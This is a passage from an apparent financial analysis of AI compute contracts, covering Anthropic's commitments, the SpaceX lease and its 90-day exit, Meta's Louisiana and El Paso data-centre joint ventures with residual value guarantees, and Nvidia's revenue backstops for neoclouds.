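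Published totals differ partly because they mix these kinds of figure. The September draft put spending with six partners at $518 billion or more, about 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use. MarketWatch then used the public filing to estimate a total of up to $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* says this estimate combined firm commitments with possible spending. Anthropic left its own total blank in October. In its amended filing of 10 November, it reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

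The contracts were also changing quickly. Between the September draft and the October filing, Microsoft's minimum rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion and SpaceX's cap from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion. Some suppliers don't appear by name. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points to the cloud company Akamai, which has disclosed a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic.

Anthropic can probably afford the next year's payments. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, roughly a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines at the end of September 2026, according to UA.News, and IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that its share sale in November raised about $81.3 billion more. Later years are less certain. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average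 of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, about one and a half times annual revenue at the third-quarter pace.

Some suppliers have agreed to let customers pay later. UA.News reports that Anthropic may cover its rent by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into Anthropic shares. This gives Anthropic more time to pay for chips it may not be using. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13% and the notes can convert into shares at 85% of the market price. Any conversion would also dilute other shareholders' stakes, so they would bear some of the cost.

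### Renewal and termination

When the term runs out, a customer without a right to renew has to bargain again. A right to extend at a set price insures the customer against price rises, because the customer will use it if market prices have risen and ignore it if they have fallen. The owner misses out on the higher market price if the customer extends and gains nothing if the customer doesn't, so it will want something in return, such as a higher price at the start.

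Most of Anthropic's large contracts allow termination for breach but not for convenience. Even after a breach, the supplier usually has a chance to fix the problem. If Google delivers working chips and Anthropic has more than it needs, Anthropic must still meet its minimum commitment.

The Broadcom leases protect the customer as well as burden it, because they bind both sides. Broadcom can't take the chips back if another lab offers more. A customer that wants the freedom to leave may have to let its supplier leave too.

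Lenders care strongly about termination rights. A neocloud that borrows against its customer's promised payments needs a contract that the customer can't easily end. Cape Fear Advisors notes that SpaceX, by contrast, borrows against its whole business, which makes it easier to offer a short contract.

SpaceX's prices also make it easier for the company to take the risk of a 90-day exit. At full delivery, Anthropic and Google would together pay about $4 billion a month, or $48 billion a year. That roughly matches Elon Musk's claim at a conference, reported in 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), that SpaceX was getting $50 billion of annual revenue from a $35 billion investment. If his figures are right, SpaceX would earn back its investment in less than a year, before running costs. A neocloud that needs several years of rent to repay its loans would find the risk of a 90-day exit much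 harder to take.

### The SpaceX and Anthropic agreements

When Anthropic announced its compute deal with SpaceX on 6 May 2026, it gave no price, length or exit terms. SpaceX had spare chips because it had already moved its own training from the Colossus 1 data centre to Colossus 2, according to Musk, who is quoted in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026). Axios reported that the deal turned unused compute into revenue shortly before SpaceX sold shares to the public.

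SpaceX published the main terms in its prospectus on 20 May. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026, and either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. If either company could give notice immediately, the firm commitment was at most three months' payments, or $3.75 billion. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the total for the full three years.

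On 28 May, Musk played down the length of the deal, calling it a 180-day lease with a 90-day notice period on both sides "thereafter", according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the compute back, and he promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp".

SpaceX's final prospectus, dated 12 June, added an initial period of three months before either side could give notice. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, so Musk may have been counting the notice period as part of the lease. If he meant 180 days followed by another 90, the period he described was about three months longer than the one in the filing. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* also quotes him saying the parties might renew at a lower, equal or higher price, or not at all.

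#### Why the contract text is not public

US securities rules generally let a company keep ordinary business contracts private, but require it to file any contract on which its business is "substantially dependent". On 29 May, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, asked SpaceX what consideration it had given to filing the Anthropic agreements. SpaceX could plausibly have been substantially dependent on the deal, which was worth about $15 billion a year, compared with the company's total 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion.

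*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and describes SpaceX's reply of 1 June. SpaceX argued that it could "easily" redeploy the capacity to other customers because frontier AI compute was scarce, or use it for its own models. It added that either party's right to end the contract on 90 days' notice was inconsistent with substantial dependence.

The first argument is sound as long as the shortage lasts. In a glut, SpaceX might have to accept a much lower price or leave the chips idle. The second argument is weaker, because a business can depend heavily on a customer that is free to leave, and that freedom makes the dependence more dangerous.

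SpaceX's later results also make its position harder to defend. Its "Customer B", which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5.03 billion. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November, SpaceX was earning more than half of its revenue from renting compute to these two companies. Losing both at a bad moment would probably hurt SpaceX a great deal, though it might find other tenants.

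#### The October terms

Anthropic's prospectus showed that the companies had signed and amended several agreements between May and October. The monthly payment at full delivery, which Anthropic expected in December, had risen to about $3.1 billion, nearly two and a half times the June figure. The cap had reached $120.5 billion. The first agreement gave no right to cancel before January 2027, and the second gave none before March 2027.

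After that, either side can give 90 days' notice. The filing gives only the months when the initial periods end, so the exact exit dates are uncertain. Cape Fear Advisors count from the start of each month and put the earliest exits in early April and at the end of May. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) puts them in late April and late June.

Even with the later dates, most of the $120.5 billion headline figure depends on neither company giving notice. If Anthropic paid the full $3.1 billion a month from December 2026 through June 2027, the total would be about $22 billion. The actual commitment for those months is probably lower, since one agreement could end before the other. Payments up to November are additional.

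The amendment therefore gave both sides more certainty for a few months, at a much larger scale. Anthropic kept the same terms in its filing of 10 November. A day later, an unconfirmed account of an Anthropic meeting with analysts suggested that the deal would not last beyond mid-2027. Musk answered that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, Infobae reports. As of 17 November, there was no report that either company had given notice.

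#### The right to "reclaim the compute"

Soon after the deal became public, Musk wrote that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) called this a kill-switch clause but noted it was not in the press release.

The terms the two companies have disclosed don't give SpaceX this right. The disclosed exit is the 90-day notice, which either side can use for any reason, but not before January 2027. SpaceX could take the chips back in 2027 over harm to humanity, but it could also do so because another customer offered more money. Three months is a long time to wait if an AI model is doing serious damage.

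The full contracts may contain a stronger right, such as one that lets a provider suspend a customer for breaching its usage rules. Outsiders can't check, because SpaceX decided it did not have to file the agreements. Willison is also concerned that Musk himself would presumably decide what counts as harm. In February, three months before the deal, Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". A vague standard applied by a competitor would give Anthropic good reason to worry about its supply, and would be a poor substitute for a safety rule that both sides could test against evidence.

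### Does a short exit bring flexibility or leverage?

Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX CFO Sees No ‘Magic Wand’ For Anthropic’s Data Center Plans* reports that SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, said short contracts earn a "much higher return". He also said they let the company sell to customers with urgent needs or keep the chips for its own products.

The arrangement also benefits Anthropic, which plans to replace expensive short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. Of the agreements Anthropic names, only those with SpaceX let it leave on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop them first. If its growth stalled, Anthropic would still owe Google and Amazon their minimums but could stop paying SpaceX within months.

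The venture investor Chamath Palihapitiya, however, argued on a podcast in November that if data centre capacity became scarcer, SpaceX could use the clause to cancel and offer Anthropic a new contract at two or three times the price, which Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. He expected newly elected Democratic governors to make this more likely by ending tax breaks for data centres and slowing construction. This is the hold-up problem, but it arises from the notice period rather than from a term missing from the contract.

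Musk replied that the clause also puts SpaceX at risk, since its revenue would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap. The clause does give both parties the same right to cancel, but the party that could more easily replace the other within 90 days has more power. During a shortage, SpaceX can look for new tenants or give the chips to its own AI lab. Anthropic would have to find several hundred thousand chips, and most of the conditional capacity it has ordered elsewhere will not arrive until after September 2027.

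There is still a limit to what SpaceX could charge. Doubling the fee would bring it to $6.2 billion a month and tripling it to $9.3 billion, while Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter averaged about $5.7 billion a month. Even after several months of fast growth, Anthropic might prefer to turn some customers away, delay training or pay a premium for smaller amounts of compute elsewhere. SpaceX would also risk losing a very large part of its own revenue. A smaller increase seems much more plausible than the one Palihapitiya describes.

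On balance, the clause favors SpaceX while chips are scarce and would favor Anthropic in a glut. Unlike an ordinary landlord, SpaceX would also benefit from slowing down a competitor if it took the chips back. Anthropic could reduce its risk with a longer notice period, a gradual handover or a limit on price increases at renewal. Musk has promised a reasonable off-ramp, but neither company has disclosed a term that would enforce that promise.

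### Do fixed payments make it costlier to pause training?

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. The delay raises the question of whether a lab with huge fixed payments can afford to stop. The analysis below is inferred from the payment terms, since Anthropic has not said that they played any part in its decision.

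A lab that has reserved 10,000 chips at $2.50 per chip per hour still owes about $25 million if it pauses training for six weeks. A lab that rents by the hour would pay nothing for that time. In this simple case, fixed payments make a pause more expensive.

But the lab can still use the reserved chips for something else. If that work brings in at least $2.50 an hour, the fixed payment adds nothing to the cost of pausing. The lab may still fall behind its competitors, but that would also happen if it rented by the hour.

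Anthropic is in a good position to move chips to other work. It treats its compute as a single pool for training, research and customers, and says customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply, according to Tom's Hardware. During a training delay, it could serve more customers, run more safety experiments or buy less short-term compute, which is expensive. Some capacity might still sit idle because different jobs need different arrangements of chips.

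If the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 were spread evenly, six weeks would cost about $8.1 billion. At least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Applying that share gives a rough upper limit of $5.4 billion for six weeks of idle chips. The real cost was surely far lower, because the delay affected only one part of this work and the payments will be larger later in the year.

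A pause by the whole industry would be more difficult. Every lab would have spare training chips at once, so rents would fall and few labs would want to sublet. The labs could still serve customers with their existing models, but probably at lower prices. Yet a shared slowdown is the kind Anthropic has said it wants. thezvi concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone, and that it believed it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to speed up its own research. The November delay shows that Anthropic was willing to slow down slightly more than that, at least for six weeks.

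For a short delay, fear of falling behind probably matters more than the compute bill. Over a year or more, the bill would matter much more, because Anthropic agreed to its payments on the assumption that its revenue would keep growing. If a pause kept it from releasing better models, it might struggle to earn enough from the old ones to make them.

The SpaceX exit would help little with a short pause, because Anthropic could not give notice before January 2027 and would then have to keep paying for another 90 days. In a year-long pause, it could save Anthropic up to $3.1 billion a month once both agreements had ended. None of the exits that Anthropic has disclosed depends on a safety reason, but a contract could let a lab defer its minimum payments while it pauses for safety. The supplier would want compensation for the idle chips and would need some way to tell a real safety pause from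 a fall in demand.

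## Joint ventures and the risk that a data centre loses its value

SpaceX could offer a 90-day exit because it expected to find another use for its chips quickly. Investors in a new campus built for a single tenant can't be so confident, because the buildings can't be moved and other companies may not want them. Large cloud companies usually sign leases of at least ten years, according to Bisnow. But in October 2025 Meta found investors for a $27 billion data centre campus in Louisiana that it can leave four years after its leases begin. In return, Meta promised that if it leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, it will cover the difference, up to a limit.

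### Why Meta wanted only a fifth

Meta will use all of the campus, called Hyperion, and could have borrowed the money in its own name, probably more cheaply. *Study* (findvalue23) compares the 6.58% interest rate on the campus's debt with 5.44% on Meta bonds due in 2053. The difference comes to about $310 million for a year in which the full amount is outstanding. The paper estimates a total of about $6.5 billion over 24 years, which is too high because it assumes that the borrower repays nothing until the end, when in fact it will repay the debt gradually.

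This money buys Meta, among other things, the chance to change its mind. The $27 billion pays for the buildings and for long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not for the chips. In *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), the rating agency Moody's puts the useful life of a data centre's key technology at four to six years, so when Meta decides whether to renew a lease, it will also be deciding whether to fill the building with new chips. At findvalue23's estimate of $35 billion to $42 billion of Nvidia chips per gigawatt, filling a two-gigawatt campus like Hyperion would cost at least $70 billion, far more than four years' rent.

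The venture also keeps the debt off Meta's balance sheet. Before closing the deal, Meta checked with the rating agencies Moody's and S&P that the structure wouldn't hurt its credit rating, according to the Bloomberg columnist Ren. A company planning to borrow much more for AI may be willing to pay extra on one project to keep its other loans cheap.

Meta's 20% stake gives it a share of any rise in the campus's value. The stake probably also reassures the other investors, since Meta manages the construction.

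### The Louisiana venture step by step

Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture. Meta (2025) announced that each side had agreed to pay its share of the development cost. Meta handed over the land and unfinished buildings, the Blue Owl funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture then paid Meta about $3 billion. So Meta received cash at the start but still has to help pay for construction. Global Finance's *The New Power Of Private Credit* puts Meta's contribution at $5.76 billion.

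Most of the money comes from lenders. Beignet Investor, a special purpose vehicle that holds the majority stake in the venture, issued $27.3 billion of notes, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* (2025). S&P rated the notes A+, one notch below Meta's own rating. They mature on 30 May 2049, according to MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026).

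Meta's leases will start in 2029 and commit it to about $12.31 billion of rent over the first four years, or about $3.1 billion a year, according to its quarterly report for March 2026 (Meta, 2026). Each property has its own lease, which Meta can renew for a total of up to 20 years, so it could in principle keep some buildings and leave others.

Meta also takes on most of the risk of late or expensive construction. findvalue23, drawing on S&P's summary of the terms, reports that Meta must pay full rent from 1 June 2029 even if the buildings aren't ready, although it gets credits that it can recover gradually. Meta must also pay any construction costs above 105% of the budget. Making Meta alone bear these costs makes some sense because it is in charge of construction.

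Meta provides a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operations. The guaranteed amount starts at about $28 billion for the whole campus and falls over time.

The guarantee runs out about four years before the notes mature, but the timing of Meta's lease renewals probably closes this gap. If the leases start in 2029 and Meta keeps renewing, its last renewal decision takes effect in 2045. If Meta leaves then, the guarantee would presumably still apply. If it stays, it owes rent until 2049, when the notes mature.

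### What Meta pays if it leaves

A residual value guarantee is a promise to make up some or all of the shortfall if an asset is worth less than a set figure at a set time. Let G be the guaranteed figure and V the property's value when the tenant leaves. If the conditions in the contract are met, the tenant pays:

max(0, G − V)

If G is $20 billion, the tenant pays $8 billion when V is $12 billion and nothing when V is $24 billion. Meta's filing also mentions "certain other conditions" without describing them, so a tenant that leaves a building worth less than G may not always have to pay.

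Suppose the noteholders are still owed $17 billion when the tenant leaves, and the venture's owners keep whatever remains from a sale after the noteholders are repaid. The table treats the notes as the venture's own debt, which is simpler than the Louisiana arrangement. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Outcome | Tenant pays under the guarantee | Noteholders receive | Owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|
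| Tenant leaves, V = $24 | $0 | $17 | $7 |
| Tenant leaves, V = $12, guarantee applies | $8 | $17 | $3 |
| Tenant leaves, V = $12, guarantee doesn't apply or the tenant can't pay | $0 | $12 | $0 |
| Tenant renews | $0 | Scheduled payments, out of the rent | Rent left after those payments |

When the guarantee applies, the tenant covers any fall in the campus's value below $20 billion. The noteholders lose nothing, and the owners receive as much as if the campus had sold for $20 billion. Without the guarantee, the noteholders lose $5 billion and the owners lose everything. A tenant that renews can also lose money if its rent is above the market rate. A tenant that owns a fifth of the venture, as Meta does, also gets back a fifth of whatever the owners keep.

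The noteholders are fully safe only if the guaranteed figure is at least as large as the debt owed to them. If G were $15 billion in this example, the tenant would pay $3 billion and the noteholders would be $2 billion short. In Louisiana the guarantee starts slightly above the $27.3 billion of notes. MTS cites an analysis by Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan, who found that the guarantee stays above the remaining debt on every relevant date, but the full schedule isn't public.

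Blue Owl's position is less clear. *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (Miller, 2026), a filing to the Louisiana energy regulator, relies on a Wall Street Journal report that Meta would also cover Blue Owl's investment plus a profit. Meta's published figures don't confirm this. The guarantee initially exceeds the notes by only about $0.7 billion, while Miller puts Blue Owl's investment at about $3 billion. Blue Owl could be fully covered later if the debt falls faster than the guarantee.

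#### How free is the exit?

Suppose the tenant in the example pays $3 billion a year in rent. If it leaves when the campus is worth $12 billion, it saves $12 billion in rent over the next four years but owes $8 billion under the guarantee. Ignoring later renewals, it should leave only if four more years of use are worth less to it than the $4 billion difference.

If Meta finds a better site while other companies still want data centres, it can leave Hyperion and probably owe little. But if the whole AI industry shrinks, Meta may want to leave just as the campus loses most of its value, and leaving would then cost it more. Miller thinks weaker demand for AI is the likely reason Meta would leave.

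Lenders valued the guarantee. Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) describes it as decisive in a bidding war to finance the campus. The Information reports that S&P's analysts considered the project itself fairly risky but thought Meta's support reduced that risk. Perera's *The Clocks on One Building* (2026) says that S&P expected income to exceed scheduled debt payments by only 12%, even with Meta's rent. It adds that a sale process must begin promptly after Meta leaves, and that the guarantee money should arrive soon afterwards even if nobody has bought the property.

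That speed helps noteholders, but someone will have to estimate V before a sale establishes it. A $1 billion error in the estimate could cost Meta or the investors $1 billion, unless the contract provides for a later correction to the payment.

#### Electricity customers

The guarantee protects investors, but other people also depend on Meta staying. The utility Entergy is building three gas plants to serve the campus, originally projected to cost $3.2 billion. If Meta left and nobody else needed the power, households and businesses might have to help pay for the plants.

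Meta owned Laidley, the company that signed the electricity contract, when the regulator approved the plants in August 2025, and Meta guaranteed some of Laidley's obligations. The new venture now owns Laidley. Miller, acting for two advocacy groups, argues that the change of ownership leaves electricity customers with much weaker protection, and asks whether Entergy would be paid before the venture's investors.

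Some of this argument is overstated. Meta's four-year leases don't shorten the 15-year electricity contract, and selling most of Laidley may not release Meta from a guarantee it has already signed. But the question of who gets paid first is a good one. Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe* reports that the regulator declined to investigate.

### Who has to report the debt?

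A company that controls another business normally has to consolidate it, which means including that business's assets and debts in its own accounts. The majority shareholder usually has control, but shareholdings may not show who controls a special purpose vehicle when contracts determine who runs it and who loses money if it fails. US accounting rules have a separate test for such vehicles, known as "variable interest entities".

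deepquarry and McKenna, in *Beyond the hype*, quote the test from a guide by EY, Meta's auditor. A company must consolidate the entity if it has both of the following:

- the power to direct the activities that most significantly affect the entity's economic performance
- a duty to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the entity

In March 2026 Meta put its maximum loss from the Louisiana venture at $45.99 billion, including its stake, its rent, its future construction funding and the full guarantee. It is very unlikely to lose that much, because the guarantee will have fallen by the time Meta can leave and the campus will probably be worth something. But its exposure is still clearly significant, so its case for keeping the venture off its balance sheet depends on lacking power over the venture.

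Meta's stated reason is that it has no power to direct the most important activities, which it says are those involved in remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. This has some logic, because the venture mostly collects rent while Meta is the tenant, and its results could vary much more after Meta leaves.

Jonathan Weil of The Wall Street Journal wrote that the outcome "looks too good to be true, and it probably is", in a column quoted in Pixel Envy's *Meta's Accounting of Its Louisiana Data Centre 'Strains Credibility'*. GMT8 Press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) objects that Meta knows how to run data centres, while Blue Owl is an investment company. Meta also decides whether the campus needs a new tenant. That decision could easily matter more to the venture than anything Blue Owl does afterwards, so Meta's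 conclusion is debatable even if the rules allow it.

EY listed the issue as a "critical audit matter", meaning one that required especially difficult judgment. McKenna and deepquarry point out that EY accepted Meta's treatment and that auditors use the label for many kinds of complex questions, though some readers took it as a warning that the accounts were wrong.

#### Two possible payments, neither of them a liability

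Moody's raises a different problem, which would remain even if Meta were right about consolidation. Under US accounting rules, a company includes rent for a renewal period in its lease liability only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's interprets as a likelihood above 70%. The company records a payment under a residual value guarantee only if that payment is probable.

Suppose Meta has a 60% chance of renewing a lease and a 40% chance of leaving. It reports no liability for the future rent, because renewal isn't certain enough, and none for the guarantee payment, because leaving isn't probable. Yet it will either renew and owe rent, or leave and possibly owe money under the guarantee.

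IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) quotes David Gonzales of Moody's as saying the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics" of the deal. S&P, by contrast, added nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee because an independent appraisal valued the campus well above the guaranteed amount. An appraisal made during a boom is weak evidence of what the site would fetch in a slump, though S&P said it would keep monitoring the gap between the campus's value and the guaranteed amount.

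The disagreement matters beyond Meta. According to Moody's, the five largest US hyperscalers had $969 billion of lease commitments at the end of 2025, including $662 billion for leases that hadn't started. Villpress' *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting* reports that four Democratic senators asked US financial regulators in January 2026 to investigate AI-related debt and cited Meta's venture as a prime example.

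#### Control of the accounts and control of the computing

The consolidation test depends on who makes the decisions that most affect the venture's finances, not on who chooses which AI models to train there. Meta can therefore say that it doesn't control the venture and still decide what every computer on the campus does. It will be both the tenant and the property manager. The Blue Owl funds own four times as much of the venture as Meta but have no disclosed role in running the machines.

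A regulator that wanted to stop a dangerous training run at Hyperion would have to go to Meta, though the ownership percentages and the balance sheet would do little to show this.

### El Paso and Stargate

In July 2026, Meta (2026) and the investment firm BlackRock announced nearly the same structure for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas. Meta will again be the only occupant at first and will manage construction and the property. Its leases again last four years, with renewals for up to 20 years and a guarantee for the first 16.

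| | Louisiana | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of 80% | Blue Owl funds | BlackRock funds |
| Development cost | About $27 billion | About $14 billion |
| Debt | $27.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Guarantee at the start | About $28 billion | About $13 billion |
| Guarantee as a share of cost | 104% | 93% |
| Guarantee as a share of debt | 103% | 104% |

The law firm Milbank (2026), which advised the banks, puts the El Paso debt at $12.6 billion. On either figure, both guarantees start slightly above the debt, so the lenders get similar protection. BlackRock's funds may be a little more exposed than Blue Owl's, because the El Paso guarantee starts below the cost of the campus.

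Capacity reports that the El Paso vehicle faced higher borrowing costs, and describes Meta's private partners as carrying the residual value risk. That description is misleading for the first 16 years. If Meta leaves during that time and the guarantee applies, Meta pays for any fall in value below the guaranteed figure, and its partners bear only the loss above that figure. The partners are more exposed after that, or if the conditions for a payment aren't met.

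Stargate divides the roles differently. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank created this $500 billion joint venture in January 2025, according to Parameter, but other companies can own and build the individual sites. At two of them, in Texas and Wisconsin, the developer Vantage Data Centers borrows the money and builds the data centres, and Oracle uses them to supply computing to OpenAI. findvalue23 reports that banks prepared $38 billion of loans for the two sites.

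In Louisiana, Meta is the tenant, part-owner, guarantor, manager and user of the computing. At the Vantage sites, these roles are split among companies. Vantage owns the buildings, Oracle rents them and runs the chips, and OpenAI uses the computing. If OpenAI fell behind on its payments to Oracle, Oracle would probably still owe rent to Vantage.

The deal for an Oracle campus in Michigan also addresses the risk of lost value differently. The company that owns the campus, formed by the developer Related Digital and Blackstone, has issued $14 billion of notes. According to the rating agency KBRA (2026), Oracle has leased the whole campus under "triple-net" leases, which make the tenant pay taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as rent, and its parent company guarantees the leases. Clifford Chance (2026), which advised on the deal, includes it among those in which the tenant's lease runs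 until the bonds mature.

With a lease of that length, noteholders depend mainly on Oracle paying its rent and much less on the campus's resale value. Oracle has no early exit like Meta's, but it doesn't have to guarantee the campus's value in four years. KBRA rated the notes BBB, several notches below S&P's rating for the Hyperion notes. Since noteholders in both deals rely heavily on the tenant, much of the difference probably reflects Oracle's weaker credit.

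### Reserved matters, funding, deadlock and exit

A joint venture agreement usually lets one partner handle daily operations but lists some decisions, called reserved matters, that need the other partner's consent. These can include the budget, new borrowing and the release of capacity to customers. Long lists protect a minority owner but can slow a project that needs quick decisions.

Ankura, a consulting firm, says that partners in AI infrastructure ventures most often reach deadlock over the mix of customers, the allocation of capacity and the pace of investment. Meta's leases prevent much of the potential conflict over the first two, because Meta rents the entire campus. Partners have more to disagree about when a venture has several customers. Mondaq describes such a venture between Blackstone and the data centre company Digital Realty. The venture will have about 500 megawatts of capacity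 in Frankfurt, Paris and Northern Virginia. Blackstone owns 80%, but Digital Realty manages the sites for a fee. The manager of such a venture might want to rent everything to one AI lab, while the investor might prefer several customers in case the lab fails.

Funding duties require partners to contribute more money as the project needs it. Suppose the partners in an 80/20 venture have contributed $800 million and $200 million, and the venture then asks for another $100 million. If the smaller partner can't pay its $20 million and the larger one pays the full $100 million, the smaller partner's stake falls from 20% to about 18%. Many agreements also impose a penalty, because one missed payment can halt construction. Meta and Blue Owl have disclosed their duty to fund the Louisiana campus, but not what happens if one of them fails to do so.

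Common ways to resolve a deadlock include referring the dispute to senior executives or an independent expert. Some agreements also let one partner name a price at which the other must either buy the first partner's stake or sell its own. This method works badly when one partner is also the data centre's only tenant, because the tenant knows whether it plans to stay and the other partner may not. It also favours whichever partner can raise the money to buy.

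An investor may want to sell long before the notes mature. A right of pre-emption lets the remaining partner buy the stake first. An AI company could use this right to keep a competitor from becoming its co-owner. Tag-along rights let a minority owner join a sale on the same terms, and drag-along rights let the majority force the minority owner to join. These rights are hard to price because an empty building with a secure power supply can, according to Mondaq, be worth two or three times as much as a similar one without it.

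Meta hasn't published the reserved matters, the deadlock procedure or the rules for selling a stake in either venture. According to MTS, the voting rights and complete lease terms for Louisiana are in a document that only qualified investors can see.

#### Do investors have a say over AI workloads?

No disclosed term in either of Meta's ventures lets its partners or the noteholders inspect, limit or stop the computing. The closest power to this is power over remarketing, which Meta says it does not have. If Blue Owl's side has it, it could help choose the next tenant and might refuse an AI developer it considered reckless, but only after Meta had left.

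The private leases may ban illegal use, as many commercial leases do. An investor would find it hard to enforce such a ban, since Meta manages the buildings and runs the computers inside them. Investors also have little financial reason to check how Meta uses the computers. Meta owes the same rent whether it uses the chips to recommend videos or to train a dangerous model, and the guarantee depends on the value of the property.

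## Guarantees from chipmakers and cloud companies

Meta could guarantee the value of its own campuses because investors trust it to pay. Most neoclouds and AI labs are too young or too deeply in debt for such a promise to reassure landlords or lenders. A landlord may need 15 or 20 years of rent to recover the cost of a building, and a neocloud's lenders may need five years of customer payments. Both therefore ask for a backstop from a company with better credit, often a chipmaker or cloud provider that wants the project to go ahead.

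A neocloud can borrow at a much lower interest rate when a company with strong credit supports the debt. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) compares two kinds of CoreWeave debt. CoreWeave pays about 10% on unsecured five-year bonds, but 5.9% on the fixed-rate part of a loan that relies on Meta's promise to pay for the computing. Applied to the full $8.5 billion loan, that difference would be about $350 million a year.

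Without a guarantee from a chipmaker or cloud company, a neocloud may not be able to start. Lenders want a customer contract, customers want evidence that the neocloud can pay for the chips, and data centre owners want both. A five-year contract with a hyperscaler solves the problem, but leaves little capacity for startups that want chips for only a few months.

### A minimum revenue from Nvidia

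In mid-2026 Nvidia introduced a backstop for selected neoclouds. The neocloud buys Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia agrees to rent whatever capacity the neocloud can't sell to anyone else. In return, Nvidia can receive a share of what the neocloud earns above the guaranteed level.

Let R be the revenue the neocloud could earn from the market, F the guaranteed minimum (the floor) and s Nvidia's share of anything above it. The neocloud keeps:

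max(R, F) − s·max(0, R − F)

The table uses illustrative numbers, with a floor of 100 and a share of 30%.

| Market revenue | Nvidia pays | Nvidia receives | Neocloud keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 140 | 0 | 12 | 128 |

Nvidia gets something for the 30 it pays in the first row, because it can use the unsold capacity for its own research.

Nishball and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells advice to lenders in this market, give a similar example with prices per chip-hour. These prices are also illustrative. In the first year the neocloud charges customers $6.75 and the floor is $3.68. Nvidia takes 40% of the difference, or $1.23, and the neocloud keeps $5.52. Rents would have to fall by about 45% to reach the floor.

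Nvidia has disclosed the size of the program but not the floor prices or its revenue share. Its commitments totaled $36 billion at the end of July 2026, typically over six years, according to its quarterly report (Nvidia, 2026). The amount falls as other customers, or Nvidia itself, use the capacity. A neocloud can stop supplying Nvidia whenever another customer offers a better price, but Nvidia has no matching right to leave. Nvidia warns that it may be unable to use or resell all the capacity it has promised to buy.

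The neocloud can keep more if the floor applies to each chip rather than to its total revenue. Suppose half the chips would earn 140 each and nobody wants the other half, so the average is 70. If the floor applies to the total, the neocloud keeps an average of 100 per chip. If it applies to each chip, the neocloud keeps 128 on the busy ones and 100 on the idle ones, an average of 114. Nvidia's description suggests something closer to a per-chip floor, since its duty shrinks as the neocloud finds customers for particular capacity.

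A floor also weakens the neocloud's incentive to find customers. If the floor on total revenue is 100 and the neocloud raises its revenue from 70 to 90, it still ends up with 100 and Nvidia gets all the benefit. Setting the floor low limits this problem. Nishball and colleagues expect a neocloud that relies entirely on Nvidia's payments to earn a return of about zero or slightly less, though it could still repay its loans. Lenders typically want cash flow at the floor to be at least 1.3 times the debt payments.

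In the same model, a neocloud that rents its chips for a year at a time earns 25.4% a year with the backstop and 40.7% without it. The higher return is of little use to a neocloud that can't borrow without the backstop. But a neocloud with a long contract from a strong customer would give up revenue for protection it doesn't need.

The arrangement gives Nvidia little say over who uses the chips. The neocloud chooses its own customers, and Nvidia decides what to run only on capacity it ends up buying. But Nvidia influences which neoclouds can grow by choosing which ones to support. It has a strong reason to support several, because Google and Microsoft, two of its largest customers, also design their own AI chips.

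### The Ohio guarantees

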